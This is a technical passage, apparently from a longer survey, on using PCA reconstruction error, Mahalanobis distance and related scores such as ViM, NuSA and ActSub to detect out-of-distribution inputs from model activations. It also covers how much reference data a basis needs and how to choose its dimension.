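An engineer can easily check whether the basis depends on the choice of reference texts by fitting one basis U₁ to half of them and another, U₂, to the rest, then computing ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²/k, where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the subspaces coincide and about k/d if they are unrelated. The next step is to score the same inputs with both bases. If the rankings differ near the threshold, the engineer can move k to a point where the eigenvalues drop more sharply, if there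 is one, or average the two scores.

Stable eigenvalues don't show that the directions are stable. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) decomposed attention outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors that a layer's attention step adds to the residual stream. They did this five times, each time with a different 10 million tokens. The singular values, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal directions, varied by at most about 0.5% between runs. So 10 million tokens are enough to learn how much variance the 512th direction carries, but the experiment did not compare the directions themselves.

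### Adding text in batches

A practical way to test for saturation is to fit the basis to 10,000 activations, then 20,000, then 40,000 and so on, and plot the error on the same held-out texts each time. Doubling works better than adding equal batches, because each equal batch is a smaller fraction of the corpus than the last, so its effect would look small even if the error were still falling. The engineer stops when a doubling lowers the error by less than a tolerance chosen beforehand.

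This shows whether more text from the same source helps. Finding out whether a new source adds anything requires another comparison, and a study in medical imaging is a good example. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 1,135,082 skin images from 29 public datasets. To test whether each year's releases contained anything new, it turned each image into a vector and measured its average distance from its nearest neighbours among all earlier images.

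That distance alone is hard to interpret, because neighbours get closer as an archive grows. For each year, they therefore drew 200 random samples of the old images, each as large as the new release, and measured the same distance for each sample. They then divided the new release's distance by the average for the samples. A ratio near 1 means the new release looks like another draw from the old archive. By this measure, novelty has levelled off near 1 even though the archive has grown very quickly. The main exception was 2024, when a large collection of total-body photographs caused a spike.

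The same ratio works for a reference basis if reconstruction error replaces neighbour distance. Gröger and colleagues could resample images from the archive itself, provided they didn't match any image with itself, but a basis needs held-out text as the comparison group. Suppose held-out web text has an average relative error of 0.30. A batch of legal contracts with an error of 0.31 has a ratio of 1.03 and would add almost nothing to the basis, while a batch of chemical formulas with an error of 0.45 has a ratio of 1.5. Whether to add the formulas depends on whether the test should flag them.

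The skin atlas also shows how an archive can saturate and still have large gaps. Darker skin tones make up 5.8% of the images but 43.8% of the worldwide dermatology visits that Gröger and colleagues use as a baseline. They also found an almost empty region surrounded by pictures of nail diseases. New releases kept repeating earlier content, so the ratio stayed near 1. An engineer who keeps sampling the same websites can get the same result, and will discover the missing kinds of text only after deployment, when they cause false alarms.

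### A saturated dictionary that misses a third of the variance

The most detailed measurements of how much activation data is enough come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which usually see their training data several times. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on residual-stream activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using web text and scaling each activation to length one. They fixed the total number of activations shown in training, counting repeats, and varied the fraction of distinct activations from 1/128 to 1. They measured explained variance on a million held-out tokens.

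With a dictionary of about 32,000 entries and 1.28 billion presentations, explained variance levelled off at 0.68. The smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best result had 40 million distinct activations, and the next larger one they tried had 80 million. The bigger the dictionary, the more data it needed and the better it did:

| Dictionary entries | Distinct activations at the plateau | Explained variance |
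|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20–40 million | 0.65 |
| 32,000 | 40–80 million | 0.68 |
| 64,000 | 80–160 million | 0.70 |
| 128,000 | 160–320 million | 0.72 |

Curves of the same shape appeared at layers 5 and 25, in three Qwen3 models, and on mathematical text and Python code. Each setting was trained only once, without error bars. The plateau's position also depends on the tolerance, and the figure of 40 million activations is for a tolerance of 0.005. In a run with 640 million presentations, the 32,000-entry dictionary needed 80 million activations to saturate at a tolerance of 0.0025 and 20 million at 0.01.

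At the plateau, 32% of the variance is still unexplained, and more text of the same kind won't reduce it much. The limit comes from the form of the reconstruction, which can use an average of only 32 dictionary entries per activation. Another type of SAE with the same dictionary size settled at about 100 active entries and explained 76% of the variance. It also levelled off at 40 million activations. A flat curve therefore shows that the method has learned what it can from this source, but not that it reconstructs the source well.

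That lesson also applies to a linear basis, though the specific numbers don't carry over. A basis with k = 512 describes every activation with coordinates along the same 512 directions, whereas an SAE uses a different handful of entries for each activation. The basis also has only about 2 million parameters to fit, while an encoder and decoder for 32,000 entries have over 250 million. It will therefore probably level off sooner, though confirming this for a particular layer and corpus requires a held-out curve. Storing forty million activations from this model would take about 300 gigabytes, but PCA needs only a running mean and covariance matrix, so each activation can be discarded once it has been added to them.

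Any such curve can miss rare content. Koriagin and colleagues point out that if a feature occurs with probability p, a set of U independent activations misses it entirely with probability (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in 10 million activations has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 10 million. Adding it to the basis would barely change the mean error, because even if the feature made up an activation's whole squared length, omitting it would leave only one ten-millionth of the total squared length unreconstructed. The test's threshold, however, depends on the highest scores among familiar texts. Plotting the 95th or 99th percentile of the held-out error alongside the mean is a simple precaution, because these percentiles can still be falling when the mean is flat.

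### How much room lies outside

Even a fully converged basis is useful only if activations from familiar text vary little along some directions. Published estimates of how many such directions there are seem to contradict each other.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the residual stream uses around 90% of its full dimension and attention outputs around 60%, averaged roughly over several model families. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, 30 directions held 40–90% of the variance, which suggests a far lower dimension. *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people judge harmful prompts, ran PCA on the averaged activations of its prompts and also needed few components. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looked at what a single layer adds to the residual stream. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) studied how many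 directions a model needs to keep working almost normally.

| Source | Vectors | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Residual stream, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Web, code and papers | Effective rank 3,611 of 4,096 (88%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention output, same layer | Same | Effective rank about 2,500 of 4,096 (61%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Residual stream, Qwen3-8B, middle layer | Code only | Effective rank 2,000 of 4,096 (49%) |
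| Wang and colleagues | Residual stream, Qwen3-4B, middle layer | Web, code and papers | Effective rank 990 of 2,560 (39%) |
| *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* | One layer's update, a Llama model | 4,096 Wikipedia tokens | Clusters in about 500–800 of 4,096 dimensions |
| *Functional Subspace* | Residual stream, six models, all layers together | 200 short prompts per task | 30 directions hold 40–90% of variance |
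| *PluriHarms* | Final layer of Qwen3-4B, averaged over tokens | Prompts about harm | 42 directions hold 64%, 119 hold 95% |
| *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* | Residual stream, six models | Wikipedia | Near-normal behaviour needs 70–90% of dimensions |

The differences have at least three causes: what the researchers counted, which text they used and how they treated the vectors.

#### The measure

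Effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the singular value σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is m. Singular values are proportional to standard deviations, not variances, so effective rank gives considerable weight to directions with very little variance. For example, a direction with 1% of another's variance has 10% of its singular value.

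*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* uses the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are variances. A third measure counts the directions needed to reach 90% of the variance.

These measures of dimensionality can differ by a factor of hundreds on the same spectrum. For example, if one of 768 directions holds 93% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, one direction is enough to reach 90% of the variance and the participation ratio is 1.2. The effective rank is about 507, or two thirds of the dimensions.

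Delisle and Tan found that one direction held about 93% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small research model with 768-dimensional activations. Wang and colleagues report an effective rank of 662 for the same model's middle layer.

The same arithmetic resolves much of the conflict in the table. Suppose 30 of 4,096 directions hold 40% of the variance and the rest share the other 60% evenly. The effective rank is then about 3,750, or 92% of the dimensions, and both headline findings would be true of that layer. If the 30 directions hold 90%, the effective rank falls to about 2,470, or 60%. That is too low for the broad-text residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, so the measure alone can't explain the upper end of the range.

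#### The text

Narrow text explains more of the contrast between the two studies. Every prompt in *Functional Subspace* has five worked examples and a question, laid out the same way, with the same markers before each word. One set of prompts covers only antonyms, another only capital cities. Many tokens repeat across prompts, and the study found that markers, questions and answers form separate clusters. A few directions that separate these clusters will capture much of the variance. Wang and colleagues used a mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so explaining the contrast doesn't require a difference between models.

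Wang and colleagues found that the residual stream of Qwen3-8B had an effective rank of 3,140 on broad Chinese text and 2,000 on code. They also note that residual streams can become low-rank on narrow datasets. Narrow data doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, whose residual stream had an effective rank of 990 out of 2,560 dimensions on broad text, lower than the 1,122 for the same layer's attention output. It is therefore better to measure the layer in question than to rely on the 90% figure.

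Small samples also make text activations appear to span fewer dimensions than they do. The estimate of 500–800 dimensions comes from 4,096 tokens, which is no more than the number of dimensions in the activation space, and directions fitted to so few vectors overstate how concentrated the variance is. The estimate also covers only one layer's update. The residual stream is a running sum of many updates, and if different layers write in different directions, the sum occupies more of the space than any single update does.

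#### The treatment of the vectors

Massive activations raise the first direction's share, while scaling or filtering lowers it. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured a share of 10% after the first layer, 93% in the middle, 64% after the last layer and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, the share stayed between 4% and 5% throughout. Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, which raises the effective rank.

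Pooling vectors has the opposite effect from filtering them. *Functional Subspace* pools layers, which adds the differences between early and late layers to the variance, and a few directions can capture those differences. *PluriHarms* averages over all the tokens in a prompt, which removes most of the variation between tokens.

#### Quiet directions are not all useful

A direction with little variance may still matter to the model. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* found that even models whose variance is concentrated in a few directions need 70–90% of the dimensions to stay within 5% of normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues set the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B to zero, then restored its principal directions one after another, and needed 96.9% of them to recover 99% of the lost performance. Most of what a 512-dimensional basis leaves out is therefore information that the model uses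 on ordinary text, and the test has to distinguish an unfamiliar input from the reconstruction error this already causes.

Attention outputs look more promising because more of their directions show little activity. But Wang and colleagues traced much of this to the matrix that multiplies the result of each attention step, which strongly shrinks some directions. That matrix is the same for every input, so it suppresses the same directions for familiar and unfamiliar text, and those directions can't help the test tell the two apart.

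### One text can use half the space

In a small experiment, tailcalled (2024) examined how much of the activation space a single text needs, which averages over a corpus don't reveal. The LessWrong post, *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, describes the outcome as a null result from a few days of work.

tailcalled collected the residual-stream vectors from all layers of Llama 3 8B for a short text about the meaning of life and computed their principal directions without centring. The next step was to let each layer write only along the top n of these directions and to check how probable the model then found the text. At n = 1,886 the text became as probable as without any restriction. By this definition, one repetitive paragraph needed 46% of the 4,096 dimensions. When the restricted model wrote new text, it stayed on the subject but its grammar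 broke down, so the 1,886 directions were not enough for everything.

The post next measured the overlap between the subspaces for four texts, on the meaning of life, relativity, a team's product launch and French vocabulary. Two random subspaces of dimensions m and n in a space of dimension d overlap by mn/d on average, which is about 868 when both have dimension 1,886. The texts' overlaps matched the mn/d prediction to within about 1%, although one would expect four English prompts to share more than that.

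If each text occupied a random 1,886-dimensional subspace, three texts would be enough to fill the 4,096-dimensional space. Two would span 3,772 dimensions, and the third would cover the remaining 324. A basis that kept every direction from those three texts would then reconstruct every later input with zero error.

tailcalled then let the model generate 1,291 texts without a prompt, most of which turned out to be mathematics exercises, and counted how many of them used each direction. The least-used direction served about 625 texts, or 48%, and the most-used served nearly all. The post takes this as evidence that no direction belongs to a single subject.

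This last result is also evidence against calling the subspaces "random". If the 1,291 subspaces were random, each direction would be used for almost the same share of texts, within about three percentage points of the average. The observed range, from 48% to nearly 100%, is far wider. Some directions are general-purpose and others are more specialised, but a comparison of four texts was too coarse to show this. The post acknowledges that some directions must favour certain subjects.

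Its other caveats are also serious. Pooling all layers may hide what is specific to each, and classifying a direction as used or unused discards how strongly a text uses it. Reconstruction error depends on that strength. A direction that every reference text uses weakly has a small variance and stays outside the basis, so it can reveal an input that uses it strongly.

### Choosing k

Activations use every direction to some extent, so the choice of k depends on how much variance familiar text has outside the basis and how much an unfamiliar input would have there. The simplest stand-in for an unfamiliar input is a vector in a random direction, whose expected relative error is 1 − k/d. If the vector has length one, its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, 1/d. This holds for any set of perpendicular axes, including one whose first k axes are the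 basis, so the d − k squared coordinates outside the basis add up to (d − k)/d, or 1 − k/d, on average.

With d = 4,096, that comes to an average of 0.875 at k = 512 and 0.10 at k = 3,686, which is 90% of the dimensions. The standard deviation is about 0.007 in both cases.

The next table compares this with familiar text, using the two spectra above. Thirty directions account for 40% of the variance in the broad corpus and 90% in the narrow one. In both, the remaining variance is spread evenly across the other directions.

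| k | Random direction | Broad corpus, share left outside | Narrow corpus, share left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.993 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 512 | 0.875 | 0.529 | 0.088 |
| 3,686 | 0.100 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

A random vector stands out from familiar text in every row. Real unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect because most of their content is ordinary. Suppose an input looks like familiar text plus a component in a random direction whose squared length is 5% of the usual total. At k = 512, this component adds 0.044 to the error. If the coordinates outside the basis vary independently and follow a normal distribution, familiar errors in the broad corpus have a standard deviation of 0.0125, so the input lies 3.5 standard deviations above the average. At k = 3,686 it lies only 1.2 above, because only 410 directions remain outside the basis. For the narrow corpus, it lies 21 standard deviations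 above the average at k = 512 and 7 at k = 3,686. Real activations vary much less regularly than this, so all four figures are optimistic, but their ordering should hold.

A simple starting value for k is the number of eigenvalues above their mean, counted after the spike tokens are removed. Each direction added to the basis lowers the expected error of a random vector by 1/d, and lowers the error of familiar text by that direction's share of the variance. The gap between the two errors therefore grows as long as the new direction carries more than 1/d of the variance, which is the average share. Both corpora in the table give k = 30 by this rule. A real spectrum declines gradually and will usually give a larger number. The engineer can then shift k a little if the eigenvalues drop more sharply nearby, or lower it if the empirical and held-out errors are still far apart.

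By the same rule, no choice of k would help if all directions carried equal variance, because familiar text would then have an expected error of 1 − k/d, the same as a random vector. A broader reference corpus tends to flatten the spectrum toward this case. A banking assistant that only sees questions about accounts can use a narrow corpus, which leaves little variance in most directions. For a general chatbot, the error on familiar text at layer 15 may already be too high to detect a modest unfamiliar component, and another million pages of text would only make the estimate of that error more precise.

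## Why does plain reconstruction error fail, and what repairs it?

Reconstruction error has two weaknesses that more reference text can't fix. The error is zero for any activation inside the span of the basis, however far it lies from everything in the reference corpus. It also grows with the length of the activation vector, and in some networks familiar inputs produce longer vectors, so they can score as high as unfamiliar ones. Researchers have developed and tested most of the repairs on image classifiers, so the numbers they report don't transfer directly to language models.

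### One family of scores

The common scores are weighted sums of the same ingredients. Let x be the centred activation, uᵢ the i-th principal direction, yᵢ = uᵢᵀx the coordinate along it, and λᵢ the variance of familiar activations along it. Then

S(x) = w₁y₁² + w₂y₂² + … + w_d y_d².

Reconstruction error gives the first k directions weight 0 and the rest weight 1, whereas the squared Mahalanobis distance gives each direction i weight 1/λᵢ (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*).

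Suppose familiar points have variances of 9, 16 and 0.25 along three axes, and the basis spans the first two. The scores then rank the points (300, 400, 0) and (3, 4, 5) in opposite orders.

| Score (squared) | Weights inside the basis | Weights outside | (300, 400, 0) | (3, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 1 | 1 | 250,000 | 50 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Hotelling's T² | 1/λᵢ | 0 | 20,000 | 2 |
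| Mahalanobis distance | 1/λᵢ | 1/λᵢ | 20,000 | 102 |

Familiar points have an average reconstruction error of 0.25. Their average squared Mahalanobis distance is 3, because each of the three directions contributes its variance divided by itself, which is 1. Both points are very unusual by Mahalanobis distance, and (300, 400, 0) is the more unusual of the two, at 100 standard deviations from the mean along each of the first two axes. But its reconstruction error is zero, which is lower than the average for familiar points. Relative error doesn't help, because zero divided by the point's squared length of 250,000 is still zero.

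This is in-span novelty, and replacing PCA with a more powerful reconstructor doesn't guarantee that it will be detected. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) studies autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress an input and rebuild it. If an autoencoder uses only linear operations, it can at best find the same subspace as PCA, and it then perfectly rebuilds anomalies that lie far out along that subspace. In experiments on tabular and image data, Bouman and Heskes also found anomalies that non-linear autoencoders reconstructed well.

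### What Mahalanobis distance adds, and what it costs

The squared Mahalanobis distance is T² plus a weighted version of the reconstruction error. If all the directions outside the basis have the same variance σ², it equals T² + E/σ². For (3, 4, 5), with σ² = 0.25, this is 2 + 25/0.25 = 102. The distance therefore combines the two quantities that chemical-plant engineers tracked on separate control charts.

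In practice, the part outside the basis tends to dominate the distance. Moving 5 along the third axis adds 100 to the squared distance, while the same movement adds 2.8 along the first axis and 1.6 along the second. The 2024 paper *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* states that as the leading directions come to explain all the variance, the distance tends to the Mahalanobis distance within the remaining directions alone. This limit describes points well when they have some component in the remaining directions. The point (300, 400, 0) has none, so its whole distance still comes from the leading directions.

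Kamoi and Kobayashi tested which directions help detect OOD inputs in an image classifier with 512 features. The classifier was trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, and the OOD inputs were again pictures of house numbers. After subtracting the mean of the nearest category, they computed the distance over subsets of the directions. The nine directions with the largest variance gave an AUROC of 0.881, while the other 503 gave 0.941, about the same as the 0.939 for all 512.

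Those 503 directions were nearly useless for classifying the photographs. In a related test without the subtraction, a simple classifier that used only the first nine directions sorted 94.1% of the photographs correctly, as many as with all 512, while one that used only the other 503 sorted 20.5% correctly. Nine were probably enough because ten category means span at most nine dimensions after centring. The part of the activation that reconstruction error measures held most of what set the house numbers apart. But house numbers are very unlike photographs of animals and vehicles, and a subtler change might not show up in the same directions.

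A moderate shift within the basis can be hard to detect from a single distance summed over thousands of directions. Suppose the coordinates of familiar activations are independent and normally distributed. Over 4,096 directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. T², which sums over only the 512 directions in the basis, has a standard deviation of 32. If a shift within the basis adds 150 to both totals, the input lies 4.7 standard deviations above average on T² but only 1.7 on the full distance. This favors keeping T² and reconstruction error as separate alarms, although the engineer then has to set two thresholds and the false alarms from both add up.

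Mahalanobis distance also needs much better estimates of the small variances, because it divides by them. If the sample has 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 directions have an estimated variance of zero. With a somewhat larger sample, the smallest estimates become positive but remain too low, which gives far too much weight to directions the data barely describe. Adding a small constant to every variance before dividing limits these weights. A very large constant makes all the weights nearly equal, so the score becomes nearly proportional to the plain distance from the mean. Reconstruction error avoids this problem because its weights can only be 0 or 1.

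### When familiar vectors are longer

In 2023, Guan, Liu and colleagues traced a different failure to the lengths of the vectors (*Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). They tested ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 turns each photograph into 2,048 features just before its last layer, and they kept 256 principal directions. The OOD images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures. The reconstruction errors of familiar and OOD images overlapped so much that the score was of little use.

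To find out why, they split the length of the projection residual into two factors:

‖r‖ = ‖x‖ · sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the centred vector and the subspace. The angle behaved as one would hope and tended to be smaller for familiar images. But the length ‖x‖ tended to be larger for them, and in the product the two effects worked against each other.

Assuming a skewed bell curve for each feature, Guan and colleagues estimate that the average squared vector length is at least 393 for familiar images and at most 334 for Places images. At those lengths, a Places image needs a relative error of about 0.118 to have the same absolute error as a familiar image with a relative error of 0.100. For Textures the upper limit was 388, so length made little difference. They leave open why OOD images get shorter vectors.

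Guan and colleagues divide the residual's length by the length of the feature vector before centring. The result is close to the square root of the relative error. They describe the resulting separation as still weak, so they combine this ratio with the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's output. A classifier's last layer computes one number per category, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that category more probable. The energy score is log Σ exp(logit), which is high when at least one logit is high. They multiply it by one minus the ratio, so poor reconstruction lowers the combined score, and they flag images with low combined scores.

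This raised the energy score's average AUROC over the four collections from 0.862 to 0.888. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test missed 50% of OOD images, down from 58%. Most of the gain came from Textures, where the AUROC rose from 0.860 to 0.926. It rose by less than 0.02 on each of the other three collections.

The headline AUROC of 0.958 comes from applying the same factor to ReAct, a method that clips unusually large features before computing the energy. ReAct already reached 0.930 without PCA. The factor also doesn't help in every setting. When Guan and colleagues added it to BATS, another method that limits features, on the smaller network MobileNet, the AUROC on iNaturalist fell from 0.915 to 0.909.

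Correcting for vector length can matter more than the choice between PCA and Mahalanobis distance. Shen and colleagues tested both on an ImageNet-1K classifier and got AUROCs of 0.574 for PCA and 0.585 for Mahalanobis distance, neither much better than chance. Mahalanobis++, a version by Mueller and Hein that scales each vector to length one before fitting, reached 0.881 on the same classifier. This scaling discards length as a signal, so an engineer working with a language model should first check that familiar activations are longer than unfamiliar ones at the chosen layer.

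### Tying the residual to the classifier

Kamoi and Kobayashi's result suggests that a score based on low-variance directions and one based on the classifier's output should make different mistakes. They tested this by combining Mahalanobis distance with ODIN, a score based on output probabilities. For a 100-category classifier and a type of OOD image not used in tuning, the AUROC was 0.682 for ODIN alone, 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance alone, and 0.863 for the combination.

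#### NuSA

A classifier's last layer multiplies the feature vector by a matrix of weights, W. If there are more features than categories, W maps some directions to zero. These directions form the null space of W, and moving along them doesn't change the logits. For example, if the logits depend only on the first two coordinates, the feature vectors (3, 4, 5) and (3, 4, 5000) get the same category with the same confidence. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) illustrates this with an image that gets the same output from the network after heavy noise is added.

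The NuSA score is the length of the vector's component outside the null space, divided by the vector's full length. If the null space is the third axis, the score is about 0.71 for (3, 4, 5) and 0.001 for (3, 4, 5000). A low score suggests that the input is out of distribution. The calculation resembles relative reconstruction error, but the subspace comes from the weights, so finding it requires no reference data.

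Cook and colleagues also use the ratio in training, but this part of the paper is hard to follow. Minimising the loss as printed would lower the ratio for familiar images, even though the test flags images with low ratios as out-of-distribution.

Cook and colleagues tested NuSA on CIFAR-10, treating five categories as familiar and the other five as outliers, in all 252 possible splits. NuSA did better than several standard outlier detectors and worse than others, including one that measures the distance to the nearest familiar points. The features came from a larger network trained on all ten categories, so the outliers were new only to the small network on top of it. Cook and colleagues present NuSA as a partial solution.

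#### ViM

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, keep the PCA residual and turn it into an extra logit for an imaginary category, "none of the above". ViM stands for virtual-logit matching. The method first moves the origin of the feature space so that the last layer needs no constant term, then finds the principal subspace around that origin. The virtual logit is α‖r‖. The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones. The score is the probability that the classifier would give to the imaginary category, and it ranks images in the same order as

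α‖r‖ − log Σ exp(logit).

So ViM subtracts the energy score from a scaled residual. Suppose the average largest logit is 10 and the average residual length is 5, so the scaling factor α is 2. An image with logits of 10, 3 and 2 and a residual of length 5 gets a score of 0.50. If its residual grows to 7, the score rises to 0.98. If the residual stays at 5 but the logits are 6, 5 and 4, the score is 0.97. Either a poor reconstruction or low classifier confidence is enough to make an image suspicious. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) justifies using both by noting that the residual doesn't depend on any category and uses information that is lost when features are converted to logits.

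On BiT, an image classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, the two ingredients had quite different strengths. OpenImage-O is a varied collection that Wang, Li and colleagues checked by hand. ImageNet-O contains images that others selected because they fool detectors.

| OOD images | Average residual length | AUROC, residual | AUROC, energy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 8.16 | 0.977 | 0.811 | 0.973 | 0.989 |
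| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 0.816 | 0.636 | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 0.806 | 0.848 | 0.831 | 0.915 |
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 0.768 | 0.845 | 0.857 | 0.893 |

The residual did best on textures, whose residuals were by far the longest, and worst on iNaturalist, whose residuals were the shortest. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals, which are also common in ImageNet, so many of their features probably fall inside the basis. These photographs are a mild, realistic case of in-span novelty, and Mahalanobis distance caught much of what the residual missed on them. ViM ranked only third on iNaturalist among the nine methods that Wang, Li and colleagues compared, and they suspect the short residuals are the reason.

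ViM's advantage depends heavily on the network. On a vision transformer trained on a much larger set of images, its average AUROC was 0.962, against 0.960 for Mahalanobis distance. On ResNet-50, Guan and colleagues measured 0.858 for ViM and 0.862 for the energy score alone, and on MobileNet ViM fell to 0.772, against 0.849 for the energy score. ViM uses the absolute length of the residual, so it may do worse on ResNet-50 because familiar inputs have longer vectors, but none of these comparisons isolated the cause.

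### Low variance or low influence?

PCA leaves out directions along which familiar activations vary little, while NuSA singles out directions that don't affect the output. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that these directions can differ and that it is better to choose them by the classifier's weights than by variance.

They use singular value decomposition to factor the weight matrix, which gives perpendicular directions in activation space and measures how strongly movement along each one changes the logits. They call the strongest directions decisive and the rest insignificant, and place the cutoff so that the two parts of a training activation have about the same length on average. The insignificant part includes directions with a small effect on the logits as well as the null space, which has at least 1,048 dimensions in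 ResNet-50 because the model has 2,048 features and 1,000 categories.

The paper's best evidence concerns a direction in activation space that raises all the logits equally. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged (logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 102 and 101), so the classifier's probabilities don't depend on this direction. In ResNet-50, it lined up almost perfectly with the singular vector of the weights that has the smallest non-zero singular value. Under PCA, it overlapped with many high-variance directions, most of all the one with the highest variance. The residual from a PCA basis would therefore contain little of it.

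Zöngür and colleagues then measured how much this matters by comparing four ways of choosing the insignificant part. For each, they computed the cosine similarity between an image's insignificant part and the most similar insignificant parts from a sample of training images. Their full method, ActSub, combines this similarity with an energy score computed from the decisive part. "Near" OOD images resemble ImageNet's categories more than "far" ones do.

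| How the subspace is chosen | Similarity alone, near | Similarity alone, far | Full method, near | Full method, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.641 | 0.716 | 0.804 | 0.962 |
| PCA, with the output-neutral direction moved to the residual | 0.657 | 0.906 | 0.807 | 0.967 |
| Null space of the weights | 0.664 | 0.922 | 0.800 | 0.968 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.970 |

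Moving one direction out of 2,048 from the basis to the residual raised the AUROC for far images from 0.716 to 0.906. This is strong evidence that splitting directions by variance alone can assign an important one to the wrong subspace. The table compares cosine similarities within a subspace, not residual lengths, so it isn't direct evidence against reconstruction error. For the full method, the choice of subspace made hardly any difference on far images and a difference of about four points on near ones.

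The insignificant part isn't a reliable detector by itself either. On near images, similarity computed from the whole activation reached 0.718, higher than any row of the table. On MobileNetV2, the similarity score from the insignificant part averaged 0.762 over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, while the full method reached 0.954. Zöngür and colleagues note that they tested only image classification and that the method relies on a linear last layer.

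Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy* that the low-variance directions PCA discards often contain the signal, and that earlier PCA scores fell short partly because they used geometry alone. Their method centres each activation on the mean of a category before fitting one basis for all categories. It also checks whether the residual agrees with the classifier's weights for that category. They report consistent improvements over strong baselines on convolutional networks and transformers.

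Centring each point on the mean of its category can expose some novelty that lies within the span of the basis. Suppose familiar points form two clusters, centred at (10, 0, 0) and (−10, 0, 0), with variances of 1, 9 and 0.25 along the three axes within each cluster. Across all the points, the variance along the first axis is 101, so PCA with k = 1 keeps that axis. The point (0, 0, 0) then has a reconstruction error of zero, and its Mahalanobis distance is also zero because it sits at the overall mean. Yet it is ten standard deviations from either cluster along the first axis. If each familiar point is instead centred on its own cluster's mean, the second axis has the largest variance, so PCA keeps that one. Centred on either cluster's mean, the point (0, 0, 0) now has a reconstruction error of 100, while familiar points average 1.25.

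Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a related score that measures how much an image would add to the diversity of each category's training images. In the practical version, the score depends only on the projection of the image's unit-length feature vector onto the category's main direction. The larger the square of this projection, the lower the novelty. Because the vector has length one, its reconstruction error from that direction is one minus the same square, so within one category the two scores rank images identically. The method then averages over the most probable categories. Pasarkar and Dieng report that it keeps its performance with only 1% of the training data, which is plausible because it has to estimate so little per category.

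Zöngür's group and Gul's disagree less than they seem to. Both look for the signal outside the dominant subspace, and both use the classifier's weights, though Zöngür's group uses them to choose the directions while Gul's uses them to check the residual. The table above doesn't resolve the disagreement, because its PCA rows use neither category centring nor Gul's check on the weights.

Neither approach carries over easily to a language model. The last layer has one logit for every token in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands or more, while an activation has a few thousand entries. The layer's weight matrix may therefore have no null space, in which case NuSA would equal 1 for every input. Some directions can still have a weak effect on the output, but the output weights don't identify them for a middle layer, because all the later layers transform the activation first. Category centring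 is easier to adapt. An engineer can sort the reference texts into groups such as code, chat and contracts and subtract the nearest group's mean from each activation, but has to decide how many groups to use.

### Training the subspace with example outliers

The remaining option is to train the detector on some outliers, which is called outlier exposure. Shen and colleagues do this with their two subspaces, one for familiar images and one for outliers. The training objective rewards each subspace for reconstructing its own images and penalises it, up to a fixed margin, for reconstructing the other kind too well. It also adds a smaller penalty for directions the subspaces share. An image is suspicious if, compared with other images, the outlier subspace reconstructs it better than the familiar one does.

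On CIFAR-10, with outliers from a different set of small photographs, the method reached an AUROC of 0.987 and missed 4% of OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ordinary outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outliers, missed 14%. When the method was run without its penalty for reconstructing the wrong kind of image, its miss rate rose to 29%.

ImageNet-1K was harder, and its results help separate the effects of outliers, scaling and retraining. The AUROCs are averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

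| Method | Example outliers | Retrains the network | AUROC | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA reconstruction error | No | No | 0.574 | 84% |
| Kernel PCA | No | No | 0.875 | 49% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | No | 0.881 | 50% |
| Two subspaces, network frozen | Yes | No | 0.882 | 47% |
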